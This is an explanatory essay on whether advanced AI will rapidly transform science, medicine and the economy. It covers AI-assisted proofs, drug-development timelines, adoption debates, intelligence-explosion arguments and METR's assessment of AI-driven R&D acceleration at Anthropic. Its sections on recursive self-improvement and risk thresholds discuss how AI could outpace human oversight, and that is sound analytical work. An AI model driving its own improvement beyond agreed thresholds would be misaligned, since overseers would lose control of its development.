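A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows, but people must make sure that it is the conclusion they wanted. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted a formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed, after about a day of checking, that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

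Understanding the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis will take longer than checking it. Alpöge's attempt at a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). Mathematicians can already rely on the result, but they will have to extract the ideas behind it before they can reuse them. People also contributed to the discovery. Alpöge says he steered the search from a simpler setting towards the full problem and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

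OpenAI had already announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September, and had written its results in Lean, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result in November.

On 26 October OpenAI also released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it the next month, as Kagan-Kans (November 2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. This is half of a prize problem. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero (the "mass gap"), was still open in late November. The committee's report,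 *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026), criticised OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier human work on which the proof rests.

These results strongly support the premise that AI can supply ingenuity that people lacked. They are weaker evidence about the world's other problems, because few of those have solutions that can be tested in half an hour. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

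### Problems that need experiments

In biology, a good idea is only the first step. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job usually done by specialised biology models. The designs were meant to bind to chosen target molecules, which is how many drugs work. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, although specialised models had helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026).

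This comes close to the opening of the scenario that Kelly mocked, in which a machine designs proteins and orders them. It also supports his objection, because nobody knew which designs belonged to the 11% until a laboratory made and tested them. The delay is tolerable for this step, because if each design has an independent 11% chance of binding its target, a batch of 20 has a 90% chance of containing at least one that does. But a protein that binds its target may still be useless or harmful in a patient, and finding that out takes far longer.

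The drug rentosertib, which the company Insilico Medicine found using generative AI, has gone further. It is meant to treat a disease that scars the lungs. On 9 September 2026, the first patient received a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval. Insilico Medicine calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...*, September 2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

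Insilico announced the drug molecule in early 2021, after about 18 months of work, and the Phase 3 trial began five and a half years later. If approval comes on schedule, the whole project will have taken between ten and eleven years. An AI that did the initial discovery instantly would have shortened it by only a year and a half.

### How much faster could a cure arrive?

The table gives rough estimates, in years, for each stage of developing a drug that cures a slowly worsening disease. "Instant thinking" means that every analysis, design and plan takes no time, while cells, animals and patients respond at their usual speed. The last column also assumes that the drug works extremely well.

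| Stage | Today | Instant thinking | Instant thinking, very effective drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause and a target for a drug | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Design the drug | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Test its safety in animals | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Phase 1: safety in a few dozen people | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Phase 2: signs of benefit in a few hundred | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Phase 3: proof of benefit in many more | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
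| Official review | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **15** | **8.5** | **5.5** |

Instant thinking saves six and a half years, and four and a half of those come from the two stages before animal testing. The trials get only slightly shorter, because better planning can speed up recruitment and paperwork but not the course of the disease.

Amodei points out that many drug trials are slow because they test drugs that barely work, and a smaller benefit takes more patients to detect. By a common rule of thumb, a trial that compares two groups needs about 16/d² patients in each, where d is the drug's average benefit divided by the standard deviation of patients' results. Each group needs about 400 patients if d is 0.2, but only 25 if d is 0.8. Superhuman designers could therefore speed up trials by designing more effective drugs.

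Slow diseases and rare side effects limit this saving. Without a reliable early sign, doctors have to wait long enough to see whether a slow disease has stopped. Rare side effects show up only in large groups. To be 95% confident that a harm affects fewer than one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people without seeing it once.

The Covid-19 vaccines show how fast the process can go. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, a speed made possible by years of earlier research. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Testing and manufacture took nearly all of that year, even though it was an emergency, governments were paying and volunteers were plentiful. Amodei thinks approval should arguably have taken about two months.

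None of the totals in the table is as short as a tenth of fifteen years, but Amodei's tenfold acceleration doesn't require that. If AI scientists ran ten times as many projects at once, the first cures would still take five to nine years, but after that ten times as many would arrive every year. However, ten times as many trials would need ten times as many patients and clinics. Choosing better drugs to test would ease the shortage. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so raising the success rate from 10% to 30% would triple the number of cures without extra trials. More intelligence may help medicine most by improving this choice, though an AI would need good data on why drugs fail in people, and much of that comes from trials.

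Kapoor and colleagues complain that people often point out that clinical trials are slow without asking how to make testing faster. They suggest studying the obstacles to testing drugs in computer models and rethinking how regulators work. Some of the years in the table result from choices that governments could change, with or without superhuman AI.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection: adoption sets the pace

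A cure also has to reach people. This stage is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. They distinguish four steps: the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, the decision by people and firms to adopt those products, and the products' spread through the economy. They argue that different things limit the speed of each step, so faster invention does little to speed up the rest.

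*AI as Normal Technology* uses the electrification of factories as its model. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after firms rebuilt factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. Narayanan, in slides with the same title, sees a similar gap with AI. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI in 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since, but the gap illustrates the difference between trying a tool and reorganising work around it.

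Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can cause serious harm. Prospect magazine reports that the pair studied hospital systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and that these systems often failed in real wards. Self-driving cars took far longer than expected because unusual situations keep arising on the road. A smarter system could fix some of these failures. It could do less about the other delays listed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which include the time it takes to change how organisations work and to get through regulation.

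Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so the AI could not remove them by improving its own design. This is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to transform society as soon as they become clever enough, but a weaker answer to Amodei. Kapoor and colleagues give his prediction of a "compressed" century as an example of a view that often ignores the obstacles, but Amodei lists them in his essay and tries to estimate the delay. The two sides disagree mainly about whether capable AI would overcome those obstacles in years or in decades.

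Historical precedents suggest that adoption will take decades, but they all involve technologies that people had to learn to use. An AI that could redesign the factory, write the software and train the staff would remove part of the delay. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that adoption is slow where safety matters but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI could change. Narayanan (2026) himself says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself.

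### Problems of money and conflicting interests

The argument is weakest for poverty and climate change, because people already know a good deal about how to reduce both. Amodei was less confident about these problems than about medicine. He wrote that economies are complex and that corruption, weak institutions and distrust of new treatments are obstacles. He guessed that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI arriving.

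He described what he called a dream scenario for economic growth, in which developing economies grow by 20% a year and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, his starting figure of about $2,000 per person would rise to roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's income per person is about $13,000, so the region would come close only after ten years, and only if its population stayed the same size. The fastest-growing East Asian economies of the late twentieth century grew by about 10% a year.

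Climate change adds a conflict between each country's interest and the shared interest. In a simple example, ten equal countries can each cut their emissions at a cost of 10. Each cut produces benefits worth 50, spread evenly, so every country receives 5. If all ten cut, each pays 10 and receives 50. But a country that cuts alone pays 10 and receives only 5. Whatever the others do, each country is better off by 5 if it doesn't cut. The leaders could all understand this perfectly and still fail to act, so greater intelligence would not help merely by explaining the problem better.

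Greater intelligence could help by making emissions cuts cheaper. If inventors lowered the cost of a cut from 10 to 4, every country would gain by cutting even if no other did, and the conflict would disappear. Amodei similarly argues that AI-assisted research could make action on climate change so much cheaper that many objections would lose their force. Governments would still have to build the new equipment and deal with companies and workers who lose from the change.

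Cheaper technology does not settle conflicts in which one side wants what the other has. Amodei saw "no strong reason" to think that AI would favour peace or democracy, since it can help both sides in a fight and make propaganda and surveillance more effective. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that even AGI would not bring a "truly post-human bureaucracy". A machine can calculate the effects of a tax, but people who disagree about who should pay it still need a way to decide.

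Economic data to the end of 2026 show little sign of the promised abundance. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Most of the money went on imports, which add nothing to American output. Including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom, the gain was about 0.6%. These are effects of spending, and the construction would have added as much to GDP even if the computers had done nothing useful. The benefits of AI's ingenuity should appear as higher productivity, or more output per hour of work, and Furman called the signs of that "debatable and not large".

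Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption, which would produce figures like these. Amodei's forecast is also compatible with them, because his 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI exists. The figures would distinguish between the two views if powerful AI had been in wide use for several years and productivity had still barely changed. Even then, they would describe one of the world's richest countries, so economists would have to look at the incomes of the poor to find out whether AI was reducing poverty.

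## Would machines that improve themselves bring a singularity?

The exception Narayanan allows, AI that improves itself, is Good's intelligence explosion. Good's idea combines the claim that machines designing machines would eventually produce a superintelligence with the claim that they would do it faster and faster, so that decades of progress arrive in months. Only the second claim would amount to a singularity, and someone could accept the first but reject the second.

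### Chalmers's version of Good's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the first claim step by step in *The Singularity*. In his notation, AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Slightly simplified, the argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
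2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops a capable designer from going ahead, such as a war, a ban, or a lack of interest. Chalmers thought motivation was the most serious obstacle, so the limits that Altman and Brockman now propose could count as a defeater.

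To support the first premise, Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. He also argued that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to copy it in software.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers assumed they would use an "extendible" method, one that can be improved to produce greater intelligence. Having children is not extendible in this sense, because it produces human-level intelligence but gives parents no way to increase it. Machine learning looks extendible, since developers can add data, computing power and better algorithms, but directly copying a human brain might not be.

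Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which requires that a gain in intelligence bring at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this a proportionality thesis. If each machine builds a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 25 generations the machines are almost eleven times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains shrink by half each time, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, no later machine will ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. As evidence for proportionality, Chalmers compared the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. The difference between their brains was presumably small, but Turing helped to design the computer and most people design nothing of importance. This is one comparison within one species, so it is weak evidence about whether the gains would continue far above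 the human range.

Chalmers also allowed for long timescales. "Before long" could mean centuries and "soon after" could mean decades, so his conclusion would hold even if superintelligence emerged gradually during the 2200s. He made a separate argument about acceleration, which he called the speed explosion. If machines need a fixed amount of their own working time to double their speed, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so their speed grows hyperbolically.

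### Chollet's objection: intelligence depends on its surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet, then at Google, rejected the idea in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is a fit between a mind, a body and an environment, not a quantity inside a brain that its owner can increase. A human brain placed in an octopus's body, for example, might not even learn to move it. He also argued that most of what makes people capable lies outside their heads, in language, tools, books and other people, so a brilliant person born 10,000 years ago could not have designed a computer. He concluded that a machine that improved only its own "brain" would soon be limited by its surroundings.

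Yudkowsky replied the same year that one design can cope with a very wide range of environments, since the human brain evolved for life in small foraging bands and then took people to the moon. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned Go without any human games. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

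The example works because a computer can simulate Go perfectly with very little computation. AI research is more like Go than medicine is, because its experiments run on the laboratory's own computers, but each experiment uses expensive computing time. Chollet's point about civilisation also supports both sides. Today's AI models learned from a large part of what people have written, so they start with much of the inheritance he considers essential, but they can receive it only once.

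Chollet's second argument was based on science, which already improves itself. Better science produces better instruments and methods, which produce better science. He observed that the number of scientists has grown exponentially while progress has stayed roughly steady, and he expected self-improving AI to be held back in the same way.

### Thorstad's objection: ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad developed this point in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). His main examples are areas of research where steady progress has required more and more effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, calculated that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that one slow step can hold back a whole process. If a tenth of the work in AI research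 cannot go any faster, then doing everything else infinitely fast would make the whole only ten times as fast.

He also argues that more computing does not bring proportionately more intelligence. In chess, for example, each doubling of computing power adds a roughly fixed number of rating points. This is a good reason not to assume that a program that runs a thousand times more efficiently is a thousand times more intelligent. But fixed gains can still add up. If a doubling is worth 50 points, twenty doublings add 1,000, about the difference between a good club player and the world champion.

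Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but that alone doesn't prevent an explosion, because self-improving AI would also supply more researchers. In the case of Moore's law, research effort rose 18-fold over four decades, a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of transistors per chip, even though every step was harder than the last. If chips could have done the chip research, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research, progress would have accelerated.

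### The returns model

Economists can express that balance as a single number. Software efficiency here means how much an AI can do with a given amount of computing. If it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers. Let A stand for efficiency, R for all the research effort that has ever gone into improving it, and r for the number of times A doubles when R doubles once. Then

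A ∝ R^r, and so R ∝ A^(1/r).

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The effort it supplies each month is proportional to A. To double A, total effort R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so the extra effort required is proportional to R, which means proportional to A^(1/r). Dividing the effort required by the effort supplied each month gives the time that one doubling takes:

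time per doubling ∝ A^(1/r) / A = A^(1/r − 1).

Since A is twice as large after each doubling, the next one takes 2^−(1−1/r) times as long.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With r = 1.2 the factor is 0.89, so the next doublings take 5.3, 4.8 and 4.2 months. Infinitely many doublings would take 6/(1 − 0.89), or about 55 months. With r = 2 the factor is 0.71, and they would take about 20 months. With r = 0.8 the factor is 1.19, so each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, though efficiency still grows without limit.

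| Months until efficiency has risen | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 44 | 30 | 24 | 17 |
| About 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 148 | 60 | 38 | 19.8 |
| About a million-fold (20 doublings) | 983 | 120 | 50 | 20.5 |
| Without limit | never | never | 55 | 20.5 |

This is another form of the hyperbolic growth described in the first section, because the speed of improvement is proportional to A raised to the power 2 − 1/r, which exceeds 1 exactly when r exceeds 1. The model also makes Yudkowsky's chain reaction more precise, since the loop just sustains its pace at r = 1.

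Researchers have estimated r in fields where they can compare progress with the effort behind it. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, put r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide margins of error. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both a slowdown and an abrupt explosion. Nobody has recorded how much useful research went into AI software each year, and small errors in that figure can move r from one side of 1 to the other.

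### When computing power is scarce

The model above assumes that research effort grows as fast as efficiency. But AI researchers also need computers for their experiments, and a fixed stock of chips can't run ten times as many large experiments when there are ten times as many researchers.

The simplest correction assumes that labour and computing are equally important and can partly replace each other, so effort is proportional to the square root of their product (a Cobb–Douglas function). With a fixed number of chips, four times the labour doubles the effort, and the time per doubling becomes proportional to A^(1/r − 1/2). Progress then accelerates only if r is above 2. At r = 1.2, where the first model had a singularity after 55 months, each doubling takes 26% longer than the last. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is therefore about how far extra thinking can make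 up for scarce computing.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in a Cobb–Douglas function. When it is below 1, the scarce input caps output, however much of the other is added. The table gives the speed of research relative to today if the number of chips stays fixed and the two inputs start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
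|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The first two rows are nearly the same for a tenfold increase in labour but have very different ceilings. It will therefore be hard to tell from the early part of an acceleration where it would stop.

Direct estimates don't settle the question either. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data on spending and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In one version of their analysis the elasticity was 2.58, which means labour could easily replace computing. In another it was about zero, which would stop a software explosion almost at once. The second version assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest models, as they would if ideas that work on small models often fail on big ones.

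Davidson has argued that the low estimates are too pessimistic for AI research. Better researchers can choose more informative experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop failing ones early. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. These points are reasonable, but they apply most strongly where small experiments are informative, and in the second version of their analysis, Whitfill and Wu deny that they are.

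Physical limits mean that r must eventually fall as software approaches the best possible design, since no program can do useful work without any computation. If that limit were ten doublings away and r were 2, software would improve roughly a thousandfold in 20 months and then stall. Such limits would keep progress finite, but it could still be enormous by ordinary standards. Allowing for them, Davidson and Houlden put the chance at about 60% that fully automating AI research would pack more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and at about 20% that it would pack in more than ten.

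*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) goes further, arguing that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. That would take much more than better software, because most technologies have to be developed in laboratories and made in factories, where the delays that Kelly and Amodei described would apply.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

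Until late 2026, public evidence on whether the loop had started was mostly anecdotal. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code a day, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, the researcher Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implied that coding agents had more than doubled what individual researchers could do.

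Much better evidence came on 5 November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training, staffing and the use of AI (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models during the work. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR relied on records and interviews without trying the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

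METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines a model's scores on many tests into one number, so that models given different tests can be compared. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that an estimate in an earlier Anthropic document was about 1.7, and that adding the latest unreleased models raised it to 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.) Mowshowitz considers the unreleased models decisive, because the public ones alone could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old pace.

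The result also depends on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave only 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR explained this lower figure by suggesting that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an earlier analysis of an Anthropic model, had instead suggested that Anthropic might tune its models more heavily to its internal tests and so inflate its scores. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

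The judgment covers only "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and can be marked right or wrong. AP (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Performance on well-specified tasks can differ greatly from performance in broader work. In March 2026, METR found that the maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known coding test (METR, *Notes*).

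*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident the acceleration was not explained by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. That counts against the suggestion in *Over eight months of progress in two* that the jump came from one unusually large model and would fade. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

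Readers can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR disclosed the redactions and kept control of its conclusions. It also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full version might not persuade every reader.

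Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has doubled the pace of progress compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The company's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI below that level. In a private version, which METR read, Anthropic conceded that the speed-up might already have passed two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators, according to Brinsa. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

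### Cotra's reading: a tenfold gain in labour

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the doubling implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her estimate has three steps.

First, software is only one source of progress, and the other, growth in training compute, did not speed up. If software supplied half of the earlier progress, it must now advance three times as fast to double the overall pace, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about METR's figures.

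Second, researchers need computing for their experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas function that weights labour and computing equally, so labour must rise by a factor of 4 to 9, the square of the speed-up in software.

Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce grows at much the same rate as before, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the necessary gain in labour is about tenfold. She compares it to giving every researcher ten days to work for each calendar day. That would help much more than hiring ten times the staff, because people working on the same project get in each other's way.

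Anthropic's employees informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which is surprisingly close to her figure but only weak support for it. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had actually made them 19% slower. The tools are much better now, but people's ability to judge their own speed may not have improved.

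Expectations have risen quickly. Earlier in 2026, when Anthropic suggested a fourfold gain in its employees' productivity, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that the company's models were speeding up all its employees' work by that much. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra now thinks the acceleration could reinforce itself, and that a "naive extrapolation" would imply superintelligence within a year.

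### A more sceptical reading

Even a tenfold gain in research labour would not show that self-improvement can keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the self-improvement loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's findings made him think the first link is much stronger than he had believed. They only slightly changed his view of the second link, which a shortage of computing power would weaken.

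The table of elasticities shows why. If the elasticity were 0.5, no amount of labour could more than double the speed of software research on a fixed number of chips, so a rise of 2.5 to 3 times would be very hard to explain. METR's result therefore counts against the most severe bottlenecks. But at 0.83, ten times the labour gives 2.8 times the speed, almost the same as under Cotra's assumption, and research can never go more than 32 times as fast. Davidson also notes that some algorithms may work only in very large models, so progress would depend on building more computers. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones. Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but that "it could still go either way."

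Part of the acceleration may also have come from a single change of method, the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which predates METR's assessment, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. Two straight lines fitted them best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models that rose two to three times as fast.

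Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, about eleven months into the nineteen months that METR used as its baseline. If the pace of progress doubled or tripled then and has been steady since, the pace after October 2025 would be roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times the baseline average, even without self-improvement. That is below METR's central estimate of 1.9 but within the range that would not surprise METR, and its low end matches the figure of 1.4 for all developers. Human causes could account for some of the rest. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argued in 2025 that fierce competition between companies was probably the biggest driver of progress that year.

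METR knew there could be non-AI causes but still guessed that AI was behind most of the current acceleration, based on evidence that outsiders can't see. That guess deserves some weight because METR had no payment at stake and several of its researchers had not expected the result, but it is still a guess about the cause of one change in pace. In the returns model, an r above the threshold would make each doubling shorter than the last, whereas a new method or a one-time gain from automation would raise progress to a faster but steady rate. With only one year of data after October 2025, the two are hard to distinguish. If Anthropic's index rises at twice the old rate again in 2027, a steady rate will look more likely. A rise at three or four times the old rate, without a matching increase in chips, would be strong evidence that AI progress is speeding itself up.

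## Why are these predictions hard to check?

Forecasts of superhuman AI can rarely be tested quickly. Most use terms that nobody has defined precisely, and they concern an event that could happen only once, perhaps decades from now. People may also act on a forecast and so change what happens. The claim that AI progress is speeding itself up can be tested sooner, since another year of data from Anthropic would help to settle it.

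### No agreed threshold

After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that there is no generally accepted test. Anyone who disagreed therefore had nothing specific to dispute. Hanna and Bender's *The Myth of AGI* (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta also builds advanced AI, as saying he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI.

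Predictions about test scores can also be hard to check, because a score depends on how the test is run. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. That harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the difference to the software. A forecast that "an AI will score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026" would be correct only with the second harness. ARC Prize also warns against treating even a perfect score as proof of AGI.

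People also change the standards once a machine meets them. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test that year and that this "barely made the news". Kurzweil had predicted that a machine would pass a "valid" Turing test in 2029, so whether he was right four years early depends on whether the 2025 test was valid. Béchard complains in *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* that people constantly move the targets for AGI.

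Forecasters sometimes have good reason to change the test for a prediction after a machine passes it. A person who passes the American bar exam can usually learn to do a lawyer's work, so the exam is a reasonable measure of that ability in people. GPT-4 got a top score, but the exam turned out to be a worse measure for machines. *Summits and Goalposts* compares such tests to false summits, which look like the top of the mountain until a climber reaches them, and calls the usual complaint about moving goalposts "too quick". But an outsider can't easily tell an honest correction from an excuse unless the forecaster wrote down beforehand what would count as fulfilling the prediction.

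### One event and weak evidence

A weather forecaster who often gives a 70% chance of rain can check whether it rained on about 70% of those days. Even over 100 such days, chance alone could easily move that share by nine percentage points either way. Superintelligence would arrive for the first time only once, so a forecast of its arrival can't be checked this way. A 30% chance of arrival by 2030 may be a sensible estimate whether or not it arrives by then.

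A single outcome can still favour one view over another, but often only slightly. Suppose superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 under one view and a 5% chance under a rival view. An observer who starts with even odds between the two views should multiply those odds by the ratio of the outcome's probability under the first view to its probability under the second.

| By the end of 2030 | Probability on the 30% view | Probability on the 5% view | Observer's new split between the views |
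|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives | 0.30 | 0.05 | 86 to 14, or 6 to 1 |
| It doesn't arrive | 0.70 | 0.95 | 42 to 58 |

If nothing happens, the observer will have waited years to move from 50–50 to 42–58 in favour of the sceptical view. This is also the more likely result, with a probability of 82.5% when the two views are averaged. It would take about six such results, on unrelated questions, to favour the sceptical view as strongly as a single arrival would favour the other. People who say in 2031 that the 30% forecast has "failed" will be overstating the evidence.

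Confident forecasts are easier to test. If the first view had given 90% instead of 30%, and 2030 had passed without the predicted event, the view would have been left with less than a 1 in 10 chance of being right. Hedging is often honest, but it makes a forecast harder to learn from.

The delay also gives forecasters less reason to be careful, since they may never face the result, and they can't use it to improve. Kurzweil will turn 97 in the year he predicted for the singularity, and Son will turn 90 in 2047, the year he predicted. Weather forecasters, by contrast, find out the next day whether they were right and can adjust.

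### When people act on the forecast

Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term AGI has "steered trillions of dollars in investment". A forecast and the money can also arrive together. At the January 2025 announcement of Stargate, a plan to build computing centres for AI, Son said that AGI was "coming very, very soon", with superintelligence to follow. If AGI does come soon, the money will be part of the reason, and nobody can test how long it would have taken without the forecasts.

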